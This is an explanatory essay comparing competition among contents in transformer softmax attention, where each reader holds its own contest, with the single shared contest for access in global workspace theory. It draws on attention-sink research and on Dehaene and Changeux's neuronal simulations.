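# Competition in softmax attention and competition for access to a global workspace

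## Softmax attention and global workspace theory in brief

Softmax attention is the operation that passes information between parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Global workspace theory is a cognitive science account of how a small share of the information in a brain becomes available to the rest of the brain, so that a person can report it, reason with it and act on it. In attention, pieces of information compete for a fixed amount of weight, while in the theory they compete for a place in a workspace of very limited capacity. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have commented on this similarity for some years. It became more concrete when Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported signs of a workspace inside a model built by their company, Anthropic.

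### Softmax attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* as a translation system to replace recurrent networks, which must process a sentence one step at a time. The transformer processes all the words at once. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token's position in the sequence has its own vector, a list of numbers that the network updates as it computes.

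Without attention, each position in a transformer carries information only about its own token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* with a transformer that has no attention. Such a model can predict the next token only from the present one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing earlier in the text can affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe attention's basic action as moving information from one position to another.

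Attention moves information between positions using three vectors, which the network computes at each position by multiplying the position's vector by three learned matrices. The query encodes what to look for at other positions, the key encodes what other positions' queries can match, and the value encodes what the position passes on when another position reads it. In the sentence "The dog that chased the cat barked", the query at "barked" might encode something like "a noun that could be the subject", though queries in real models are seldom so easy to put into words. If the key at "dog" matches that query well, much of the value at "dog" flows to "barked". In this example, "barked" is the reader, the position that issues the query, and what "dog" makes available through its key and value is a content.

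Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The formula compares every query with every key by taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A large dot product means a good match. The formula then divides each of these dot products by the square root of d and applies the softmax function to each reader's list of scores, which turns the list into positive weights that sum to one. Each reader receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

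Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A content with a higher score gets a larger weight, and because the weights must sum to one, any increase in its weight leaves less for the others. Contents compete at this step because each weight depends on all the scores in the list, whereas each score depends only on one query and one key.

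The division by √d keeps that competition from becoming too one-sided. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 64 and therefore divided by 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would have been 16, 8 and 0, and the first content would have taken more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. When one weight is that close to 1, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, which makes the network hard to train. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot-product attention did worse with long vectors.

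A reader thus receives a single average, which cannot keep apart several things that a position may need from several places. Transformers therefore run several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices and so its own queries, keys and values; the original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. One head can carry information about the subject of a verb to "barked" while another carries different information from elsewhere in the sentence. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Within each head, they distinguish the queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, from a different pair of matrices, which determines what the head takes from there and how it writes the result at its destination.

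A typical transformer layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Models stack many of these layers, with six in each half of the original translation model and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). The layers are connected by the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and information stays in it until a later layer cancels it out. Each position has its own stream, and only the attention heads move information between positions.

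A language model generates text from left to right, so during training it must predict each token without access to the answer. Vaswani and colleagues therefore put a causal mask on the decoder, the half of their translation model that generates the translation. The mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly zero, and the remaining weights still sum to one. In the example, "barked" can attend to "cat", but "cat" cannot attend to "barked". The encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, had no such mask. The decoder could also send queries to the encoder, so any position in the German output could attend to any position in the English input. Most current language models keep only the decoder, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

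### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars, a cognitive scientist, developed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain why the brain's conscious capacity is so small when its unconscious capacity is so large. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) illustrates this contrast. People can keep about seven unrelated items in immediate memory, or closer to four if they cannot rehearse them, and someone who hears two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. Yet the brain contains a huge number of specialised networks, all active at the same time, which parse grammar, maintain balance and recognise faces without the person's awareness. An educated speaker has a vocabulary of some 100,000 words and finds the right one in a fraction of a second.

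Baars proposes that consciousness, though limited in capacity, gives access to the brain's much larger unconscious capacity. He compares the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, the short-term store in which people talk to themselves, picture things and plan. Selective attention is a spotlight on the stage, and whatever it lights is conscious. The audience, sitting in the dark, is a vast number of unconscious specialist modules that each work on their own and all receive what is in the spotlight. Other systems work behind the scenes to shape what appears on stage. Baars calls consciousness the "publicity organ" of the brain. He took the architecture from computer models of problem solving developed by groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

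One of Baars's examples is the word "set", which means one thing after "tennis", another after "tools" and another after "sun". A reader picks the right meaning at once. In 1997 Baars held that no experiment had shown people combining two separate pieces of information in this way without being conscious of them. On his account the combination needs the stage, because information from one specialist can reach all the others only there. Another of his examples is biofeedback. People who hear the electrical activity of a single motor neuron in their spine through headphones can learn within half an hour to make it fire in drum rolls, just by listening and without knowing how they control it. Baars takes this as evidence that a conscious signal can reach almost any part of the nervous system.

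The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache gave the theory a neuronal form. Dehaene and Naccache restate it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the Anthropic study. The workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, spread through the brain but densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. It takes up one piece of information at a time, amplifies and sustains it, and shares it across the cortex.

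Contents compete because the workspace has limited capacity. At any moment the specialists produce far more than it can hold, so a content that enters keeps others out. The standard illustration is binocular rivalry, one of the examples in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024). When each eye sees a different picture, a person's experience alternates between the two pictures instead of mixing them. Attention biases the competition, whether a task directs it or a loud noise captures it. In Baars's version, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, a content keeps a stable place in the workspace only if its signal is strong and the specialists that receive it respond favourably.

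Broadcast means that the workspace makes the selected content available to all the receiving systems at once. Jonathan Birch's *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020) lists among these systems the mechanisms of verbal report, planning, reasoning and decision-making, as well as the perceptual, emotional and memory systems that supplied the content.

In the neuronal theory, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying and all-or-none event. Dehaene and Changeux observed ignition in the simulations of *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005). Every stimulus set off a short burst of activity in the two lower areas of their model network. Only activity from stimuli that lasted longer than a threshold duration spread to the higher areas, where it set up a lasting reverberation in which higher and lower areas excited each other.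 During ignition, neurons that coded for the winning object stayed active, while those that coded for its rivals were inhibited. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the corresponding change in human recordings appears about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. A stimulus too weak to cross the threshold produces a local wave that soon dies away, and the same stimulus presented repeatedly at the threshold ignites the workspace only some of the time.

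Estimates of the workspace's capacity differ partly because they measure different things. In Baars's theater metaphor, the seven items are everything on the stage, and the bright spot that reaches the audience is smaller. Dehaene and Naccache limit the workspace to one representation at a time. They cite findings that attention to one thing can blind people to another, as when viewers absorbed in a task miss a person in a gorilla suit.

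Global workspace theory most directly explains conscious access, the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience such as seeing red or being in pain. Whether the theory also explains phenomenal consciousness is disputed. Birch notes that one can read it as a theory of cognitive access alone or as a theory of experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini choose the second reading, on which a representation is experienced because it is in the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposedly harder question about experience to dissolve once science has described in enough detail how the brain processes conscious information, and they suspect that those who insist on the question are holding on to a form of dualism. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. The comparison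 with attention does not depend on resolving this dispute, because selection, capacity and broadcast all concern access.

### One word, two contests

Softmax attention and the global workspace invite comparison for two reasons. First, neither a transformer position nor the workspace can take in everything at full strength, so contents compete, and the competition favors the better match or the stronger signal. Second, both are described using the word "attention". VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, point out that attention selects what enters the workspace in Baars's theory and determines which information passes to the next stage in a transformer, though they add that neuroscience and machine learning mean different things by the term. They still think transformer-style attention could control access to a workspace. In the system they propose,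 a representation of the current task would issue a query, each specialist module would offer a key, and a good match would admit the module's content to the workspace. An exceptionally strong or surprising input would have a "master key" that admitted it whatever the query.

Softmax attention and the global workspace do not correspond part for part. In Baars's theatre, the spotlight selects content and a separate broadcast delivers it. An attention head does both in one step, since the weights that rank the contents for a reader also set how much of each content that reader receives. Softmax also gives every permitted content some weight, however small, while ignition admits one content and suppresses its rivals. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer has no obviously separate specialists for its different inputs, and that information runs through its layers in a single forward pass,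 while the brain's workspace depends on loops.

The most important difference is who receives the result of the competition. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", the position of "barked" may put most of its attention weight on "dog" while, in the same head and at the same time, the position of "cat" independently puts most of its weight on "chased". In a global workspace, if "dog" wins, every module receives "dog". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast the workspace with a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly instead of pooling their information in a shared space, and attention between positions looks much like the pairwise kind. This raises the question of whether a separate competition for each position resembles one whose result every module receives.

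## In softmax attention, contents compete separately for each reader

An attention head computes one weight for every pair of reader and content. These weights form the attention matrix, which has one row for each reader and one column for each content. When a transformer processes a text, every position is both a reader and a content, so "The dog that chased the cat barked" gives a seven-by-seven matrix in each head.

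### One contest in each row

In each row, the contents that the reader can read compete for its single unit of weight, and the reader's query settles the outcome. If s_ij is reader i's score for content j, already divided by √d, the weight is

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The denominator sums only over the contents in row i, so no other reader's query affects the result. This is a per-reader contest, meaning a competition whose result holds for only one reader.

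A small example has three readers, three contents called A, B and C, and no mask:

| Reader | Scores for A, B, C | Weights for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0.05, 0.91, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |

Suppose that reader 1's score for C rises from 0 to 3. Reader 1's weights for A, B and C become 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so A loses almost half of its share although its own score has not changed. B also loses almost half of its share, because the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and A's weight is still about 20 times B's. The rows of readers 2 and 3 do not change.

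Contents compete in softmax attention, as they do in a global workspace, but each reader has its own contest, and the result applies only to that reader. A workspace that could take A, B or C would hold one contest and send the winner to all three receivers, whereas the table shows three contests with three different winners. The readers do not compete with one another, since reader 1 can give A 0.91 of its weight however readers 2 and 3 assign theirs.

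### No limit on the columns

The total weight that a content receives from all readers is its column sum. In the example, the column sums are about 1.00 for A, 1.07 for B and 0.93 for C. They add up to three because each of the three rows adds up to one, but softmax does not fix the sum of any single column. With n readers, a column sum can lie anywhere between 0 and n. Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, call such a matrix row-wise stochastic, meaning that its rows sum to one but its columns need not. In some transformers, they saw the column sums move towards one during training.

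A content's column sum approaches n when every reader gives nearly all its weight to that content, and falls close to zero when every reader gives it almost none. Without a mask the sum is never exactly zero, but it can come as close as the scores allow. In *Attention that does not Explain Away*, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2020) count a content as "explained away" when its column sum is below one hundred-millionth. They found that most contents fell below this threshold in a single-head model that answers questions about images, so almost nothing held at those positions passed through that attention step.

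Reading a content does not change it or use it up. After "barked" has read the value at "dog", any number of later positions can still read the same vector in full. Software that runs language models relies on this. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *ZipCache*, generating a new token does not alter the past ones, so the software computes each key and value once, stores them in the KV cache, and reuses them for every later query.

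Storage, unlike reading, is limited. According to a calculation by He and colleagues, a model with 175 billion parameters, working on 64 texts of 4,096 tokens each, needs 1.2 terabytes for its cache and only 350 gigabytes for its weights. Engineers therefore try to shrink the cache, and some of their methods introduce a different kind of competition. In *KVpop*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) give each head a fixed number of places in the cache. A few tokens from the start of the text and a window of recent tokens keep their places automatically, and the remaining tokens compete for the rest. A token that loses is unavailable to every later query in that head, so the result is the same for all later readers. This competition is added to save memory, though, and attention works without it.

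Column sums don't show whether readers attend to the same contents. If all three readers in the example spread their weight evenly over A, B and C, the column sums would be 1, 1 and 1, close to the sums in the table above. But all three would then receive the same blend, whereas in the table each reader concentrates on a different content. The two cases differ in how similar the rows are, which depends on where the scores come from.

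### Shared and reader-specific scores

Some contents score highly with almost any query, and others only with particular ones. Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, separate these two influences exactly. They worked on the non-local block, an attention layer for images in which pixels are both the readers and the contents. Let q_i be the query of reader i, k_j the key of content j, and μ_q and μ_k the averages of all the queries and all the keys. Then

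q_i · k_j = (q_i − μ_q) · (k_j − μ_k) + μ_q · k_j + c_i

The product in brackets is the reader-specific part. It is large when the reader's query differs from the average query in the same direction as the content's key differs from the average key. The term μ_q · k_j is the shared part, which is the same for every reader and equals the average score in the content's column. The last term, c_i, depends only on the reader. It has no effect on the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score in a row multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

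In the three-by-three example, the shared part of each content's score is its column average, which is 1 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C. These averages differ by at most 0.33, while the scores within a row differ by as much as 3. The reader-specific parts of the scores therefore decide all three contests, and each reader has a different winner.

Now add 6 to every reader's score for B. The weights become:

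| Reader | Scores for A, B, C | Weights for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 0 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0, 9, 0 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 3 | 0, 7, 3 | 0.00, 0.98, 0.02 |

B wins all three contests, and its column sum rises to 2.93 out of a possible 3. The reader-specific scores are unchanged, and reader 1 still weights A about 20 times as heavily as C. Because softmax exponentiates scores, the extra 6 points multiply B's odds against any rival by e⁶, or about 403, in every row. Any addition above 3 would have let B win everywhere, since no rival led B by more than 3 in the original scores. In general, a content wins every contest when its lead in the shared part of the scores exceeds every reader-specific disadvantage. The contests are still separate, because each reader's weights depend only on the scores in that reader's row.

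Yin and colleagues also trained versions of the non-local block that kept only one part of the score, using city street photographs in which every pixel is labelled, for example as "road" or "car". With the reader-specific part alone, pixels attended mostly to others of the same category, with an overlap of 0.635 between attention and same-category regions, against 0.259 for random attention. With the shared part alone, attention favoured the outlines of objects, with an overlap of 0.460 against 0.135 for random attention. This may be because an outline is informative for every pixel in the image, whereas the same-category region depends on which pixel is attending.

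In language models, too, part of the score is shared by all readers, and some of that part comes from fixed weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, a bias, to every query, so the score includes the product of this bias with the content's key, whatever the reader. Kamoda and colleagues call this product the "self-assertion term", and the part that compares reader and content the "comparison term". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) breaks scores down further, into contributions from pairs of features, the separate meaningful directions that interpretability tools find in a model's activations. One group of these contributions pairs the query bias with the content's features.

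These two ways of splitting the score can lead to different conclusions about the same head. The self-assertion term comes from the weights and requires no input text, while the average query of Yin and colleagues varies with the input. If all the queries in a text are similar, the comparison term also favours the same contents for every reader, so the self-assertion term alone would understate how much the readers share.

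### When all rows are identical

If the reader-specific part vanishes, every row of the attention matrix is the same list of weights w, and

A = 1wᵀ

where 1 stands for a column of ones, with one entry for each reader. A matrix of this form has rank one, meaning that a single row, suitably scaled, generates all the others. For attention the scaling is always one, because every row has to sum to one. An attention matrix of rank one therefore always has identical rows. Without a mask, this happens exactly when any two readers' scores differ only by an amount that is the same for all contents.

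Small departures from this condition have small effects. If two readers' scores differ by at most δ for every content once the constants c_i are removed, the weights they give to any content differ by a factor of at most e^(2δ), which is about 1.22 when δ is 0.1.

With identical rows, every reader receives the same vector, the sum of all the values weighted by w. The positions can still differ, because each adds this vector to its own residual stream. But the head's n contests all have the same result, so computing one would be enough. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) found in *Global Context Networks* that the rows in some trained image networks were almost the same. They replaced the separate rows with one list of weights for all positions and lost almost no accuracy.

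For an attention head to resemble a workspace, its rows must match and must also concentrate their weight on a few contents. If the rows are identical but their shared row w spreads its weight evenly, every reader receives the same average of all the contents, and none has been selected.

### Measuring how far readers agree

The most direct measure compares the rows with one another. In *GCNet* (2019), Cao and colleagues used the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows treated as vectors. It is zero when the rows point the same way and one when they have no content in common. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which suits lists that sum to one. It is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a list spreads its weight. The entropy is 0 bits if all the weight goes to one content and 1.58 bits if it is spread evenly over three. The divergence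 is the entropy of the average row minus the average entropy of the rows, and it is zero only if all the rows are identical.

The example matrices and an even spread come out as follows:

| Matrix | Column sums for A, B, C | Average cosine distance between rows | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Average entropy of a row (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate winners | 1.00, 1.07, 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
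| B raised by 6 for every reader | 0.05, 2.93, 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Even weights | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |

Only the middle matrix combines agreement between readers with a clear winner. Even weights score perfectly on agreement, but the entropy column distinguishes them from the middle matrix.

Researchers who study language models more often measure how much weight one content receives on average. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, were interested in attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention from many readers even when they mean little. The first token of a text is the usual one. On an attention map a sink appears as a vertical stripe. For a text of T tokens, Gu and colleagues compute the importance of token k as

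α_k = (A_kk + A_(k+1)k + … + A_Tk) / (T − k + 1)

and count a head as having a sink at that token if α_k exceeds 0.3. They settled on this threshold by trial, as strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text, and they compare models on texts of equal length, for example 64 tokens. In a three-token example the threshold would mean little, since even weights already give each content an average of 0.33.

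A token's average weight does not show how that weight is distributed among readers. The first of 64 tokens would pass the threshold if 20 readers gave it all their weight and the other 44 gave it none, or if every reader gave it about a third. Weight also does not measure how much information a reader receives. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much smaller than those of other tokens, so the heavy attention it received moved little content.

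### Correcting for the causal mask

The formula of Gu and colleagues divides by T − k + 1 because the causal mask gives the first of T tokens T possible readers and the last only one. He and colleagues point out that early tokens have a further advantage, since the first readers can read only a few contents and each of those contents gets a large share. The first token can read only itself, so it gives itself a weight of one.

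Both effects appear in a text of four tokens where every reader spreads its weight evenly over all that it can see:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible readers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Column sum divided by possible readers | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

No reader favours any token, yet the first column sum is more than eight times the last. Dividing by the number of possible readers reduces the ratio to about two to one, and the remaining gap comes from the short early rows. *BatchEval* (2024), which corrects attention maps to make them easier to read, adjusts for the short rows by multiplying the weights of the reader at position x by x, since an even share for that reader is 1/x. With both corrections, every token in the example scores exactly 1. However, the corrected scores have no fixed maximum, and one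 late reader that gives a token all its weight can raise that token's score greatly.

Most work corrects column sums only for the number of readers. He and colleagues divide each column sum by the number of non-zero entries in the column. They tested this on a worked arithmetic problem in which the most useful tokens, those of the question, came at the end of the prompt. Plain column sums ranked these tokens low, while the corrected sums identified them. Hauzenberger and colleagues also divide by the number of readers, but count only readers beyond the window in which a token keeps its place anyway. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the formula of Gu and colleagues, with the same threshold of 0.3, to Mamba, a kind of model without attention layers whose computations can be rewritten as an attention matrix. Models without a causal mask don't need this correction. *Attention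 Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that refine all positions of a text together over many steps, and it averages over all tokens.

Under a causal mask, the reader at position x can attend only to the first x contents, so rows at different positions cover different numbers of contents. A fair comparison of two rows uses only the contents available to both readers, which for "cat" and "barked" are the first six tokens, and rescales each row to sum to one over them. Softmax keeps the ratios between weights fixed when other contents are removed, so the rescaled row is exactly the row softmax would give if only those contents were available.

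Under a causal mask, the first reader must give all its weight to the first token, so the full rows can match only if every reader does the same. Real heads sometimes come close to this. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98 per cent of the heads of widely used models.

### Several heads

Each head has its own attention matrix, so each position in a layer with eight heads has eight separate contests, and "dog" can win one and lose the other seven. A 30-token sentence produces 240 contests in each encoder layer of Vaswani and colleagues' translation model, and 1,440 across its six encoder layers.

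The shared part of the scores also differs between heads, because each head has its own average query. One head may have a single winner for all readers while another has a different winner for each. Two heads may also each have a common winner, A in one and B in the other, so that every reader receives both. Agreement between readers therefore has to be measured separately in each head, because averaging across heads can hide disagreement. If reader 1 reads only A in the first head and only B in the second, while reader 2 does the opposite, their winners differ in both heads. Yet averaging the two attention matrices gives both readers the same row, with half the weight on A and half on B.

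Some models let a group of heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Contents still compete separately for each head, because each head has its own queries. Hauzenberger and colleagues account for this when choosing which tokens to keep in the cache. They score each token by the head in the group that attends to it most, so a token that matters to only one head can still be kept.

Contests within a layer do not affect one another, but they do affect contests in later layers. Once "barked" has read "dog", its residual stream holds information about the dog, and its query, key and value in the next layer can all reflect it. A later position can then get information about the dog from "barked", without giving weight to "dog" itself.

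## In a global workspace, contents compete once for all consumers

In global workspace theory, contents compete in one shared contest, and the winner goes to every consumer, meaning any part of the system that receives the workspace's output. In Baars's theatre metaphor, there is one stage, and each specialist module in the audience receives whatever the spotlight picks out, even if other content would be more useful to it.

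### The three-reader example with one winner

The example with three readers and three contents becomes a shared contest if we average the three readers' scores for each content and send the content with the highest average to everyone. The averages are 1 for A, 1.33 for B and 1 for C, so all three readers receive B.

| Reader | Scores for A, B, C | Top content in the reader's own contest | Content received in the shared contest | Reader's score for it |
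|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 0, 0 | A | B | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 3, 0 | B | B | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3 | C | B | 1 |

Suppose a score measures how useful a content is to a reader. If each reader receives its own top content, the total is 9. If all readers receive the winner of the shared contest, the total is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. No other single content does better, since A and C would each yield 3. But reader 1 receives something of no use to it and doesn't receive A, which had 0.91 of that reader's weight in softmax attention.

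Each reader's scores now also affect what the other readers receive. If reader 1's score for A rises from 3 to 5, the averages become 1.67, 1.33 and 1, and A goes to all three readers. In softmax attention, the same change would alter only reader 1's row.

The shared contest helps modules coordinate. Suppose the readers are modules controlling speech, gaze and movement, and the task is to look at an object, point at it and name it. The three modules succeed only if they deal with the same object. Separate contests yield nothing here because the modules hold three different contents, while the shared contest still yields 4. VanRullen and Kanai describe a similar benefit. In their account, a workspace that can bring any combination of modules together can apply one module's abilities to another's content, and so take on tasks that no module was built for, but this takes time and effort.

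Averaging is only a stand-in here for whatever resolves the competition in a brain. In simulations by Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues, mutual inhibition between groups of neurons resolves it.

### Neurons that inhibit one another

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, attribute the workspace's limit of one representation at a time to its wiring. Connections within a specialised processor are local, so several representations can be active in different processors at once. The long-range connections between workspace neurons can excite their targets directly or excite inhibitory neurons that suppress those targets, so an active group of workspace neurons suppresses the rest. The active representation can outlast changes in the input, but it gives way to another when the brain evaluates it negatively or when attention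 fails.

Their simulation learned the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and must name the ink. Four units stood for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken responses. The word units had stronger direct connections to the response units than the ink units did, because people have far more practice reading words than naming colours. The network could name an ink colour when there was no word, and could read a word printed in a conflicting colour, without using the workspace.

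Naming the ink against a conflicting word was harder. At first the network kept reading the word, and each error raised a vigilance signal that made all the workspace units more excitable. The workspace then searched for about 30 trials, during which one pattern of activity after another appeared and errors weakened the patterns that led to them. In every run, after roughly 5 to 50 trials, the network settled on a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. The workspace does this by multiplying the input that a processor unit receives from below by a factor from 0 to 2, where 1 leaves the input unchanged. With further practice the direct connections adapted, and the workspace became inactive again.

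One workspace pattern thus raised one processor's activity and lowered the other's at the same time, a kind of coordination that separate contests lack. But the contest in this simulation is mainly between ways of doing the task, and reward determines the outcome over many trials. *Apophatic science* describes the model's workspace as a place where reward and vigilance signals combine with the input, so that the network can learn the task without explicitly coded rules. That description is fair, and it makes the simulation weaker evidence about how two perceived objects compete. Dehaene and colleagues confined their claims to effortful tasks.

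Two perceived objects compete in the model presented in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003). The model simulates the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets often fail to report the second if it appears between about 100 and 500 milliseconds after the first.

*The Neuronal Workspace Model* (Changeux and Dehaene, 2008) describes the network's four levels. At the two lower levels, A and B, representing visual areas, the groups of neurons coding for the two targets do not inhibit each other, so the network can process both. At the two higher levels, C and D, representing association areas in the temporal and frontal cortex, the groups inhibit each other.

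The first target sets off a burst of activity that spreads from A to D. The higher levels then send excitation back down, and about 80 milliseconds later the neurons in A and B show sustained firing. Meanwhile, a second target activates its neurons in A and B, but the activity cannot spread further because the first target's neurons in C and D inhibit the second's neurons there. The second target gets through if it arrives much later, when the first one's activity has faded. It also gets through if the two appear at the same moment, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit of one content unless both enter as parts of a single representation.

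A softmax has no such timing effect. Its weights depend only on the scores in the row, so the order in which the contents arrived matters only if the scores reflect it. In the simulation, the second target loses because the first already occupies the higher levels, and the same stimulus would have won half a second later.

### Ignition as the dynamics of the contest

Ignition occurs in these networks because neurons that code for the same content excite one another and inhibit neurons that code for different contents. Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, explain that neurons in the winning coalition, the group whose content prevails, fire more strongly because they receive extra excitation from one another, while inhibition weakens their rivals. They conclude that access tends to be all-or-none even though the processing that leads up to it comes in degrees.

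A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can grow. Applying softmax to the average scores 1, 1.33 and 1 gives A, B and C shares of 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29. Each round then squares every share and rescales the results to sum to one. Squaring stands for excitation within a coalition, which helps stronger contents more than weaker ones, and rescaling stands for inhibition between coalitions. Over four rounds, B's share rises from 0.41 to 0.49, 0.65, 0.88 and 0.99, whereas a single pass of softmax leaves it at 0.41.

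Inhibition alone does not explain why a weak stimulus sometimes produces no winner. The network also needs a threshold, which self-excitation can supply. Suppose each round squares the activity of a single content, this time without rescaling. Activity that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.03 after five rounds, while activity that starts at 1.1 rises to 21, or to whatever ceiling the neurons allow. Activity therefore ends up either near zero or near the ceiling, even when the starting levels are close.

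Random fluctuations in the brain would therefore push a stimulus exactly at the threshold above it on some trials and below it on others. Dehaene and Naccache describe this pattern in human recordings, where the brain's responses to such a stimulus can be bimodal, forming one strong cluster and one weak one. A graded process would produce a single cluster of intermediate responses.

The attentional blink has provided more detailed evidence. Changeux and Dehaene report that Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked people how well they had seen a word that followed another target in a rapid stream of letters. Participants answered by moving a cursor along a continuous scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility", so they could give intermediate answers, but their reports during the blink were all-or-none.

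Figures in a lecture by Dehaene (2026) compare electrical activity recorded at the scalp when people saw a word and when they did not. The early responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word, were the same in both cases. The responses diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in the late waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds.

These results fit the 2003 model, in which early areas respond alike to winners and losers and late areas do not. They do not show that mutual inhibition is the cause, since some other bottleneck with a sharp threshold could produce the same pattern. A brain imaging finding bears more directly on competition. The activity that the first target evokes in parietal, frontal and cingulate areas predicts the size of the blink. Maia and Cleeremans also describe a lasting signal from the prefrontal cortex, absent from the 2003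 model, that favours whatever is relevant to the task. In their view, such signals bias the competition without deciding it, and a salient stimulus outside the focus of attention can still win.

Changeux and Dehaene distinguish two ways a content can lose. In subliminal processing the stimulus is too weak to ignite the workspace, as in masking, where a second image follows a briefly flashed one. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, found that people fail to see the first image if the interval between the two is shorter than about 50 milliseconds. In preconscious processing the stimulus is strong enough, but the workspace is busy. A sensory buffer can then hold the content for a few hundred milliseconds, and the content may still enter the workspace if attention turns to it in time.

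Content that loses the competition is still processed in specialised areas, but it does not gain access to the rest of the system. During the attentional blink, for example, an unseen word still evokes the N400, a brain wave associated with the processing of meaning.

In the simulations that Changeux and Dehaene review, higher vigilance lowers the threshold for entering the workspace, and at very low vigilance even a long, intense stimulus produces only a brief pulse in the early areas. Very strong spontaneous activity occupies the workspace and blocks outside stimuli, so a train of thought unrelated to the present input can win the shared competition.

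### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum formalized Baars's theatre as the Conscious Turing Machine, which has an exact rule for the contest. The stage is a short-term memory that holds a single chunk of information. The audience is the N processors that make up long-term memory. Each processor submits a chunk containing its address, a message called the gist, and a number giving the message's weight. The chunks compete in a knockout tournament, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all the processors.

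Chance decides each match. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) defines a "coin-flip neuron" that receives two non-negative numbers, a and b, and picks the first with probability a/(a + b). If both are zero, it picks either with probability one half. The numbers come from a competition function f, which assigns a non-negative value to every chunk. For suitable functions, the chance that processor p wins the whole tournament is

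P(p wins) = f(chunk of p) / Σ f(chunk of p′)

where the sum runs over all N processors.

This result depends on how a chunk changes from match to match. In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), a chunk's gist stays the same as it moves up the tree, but its intensity changes to include more and more information from the chunks it has competed against. For an additive function, the winner of a match carries the two chunks' combined value into the next round.

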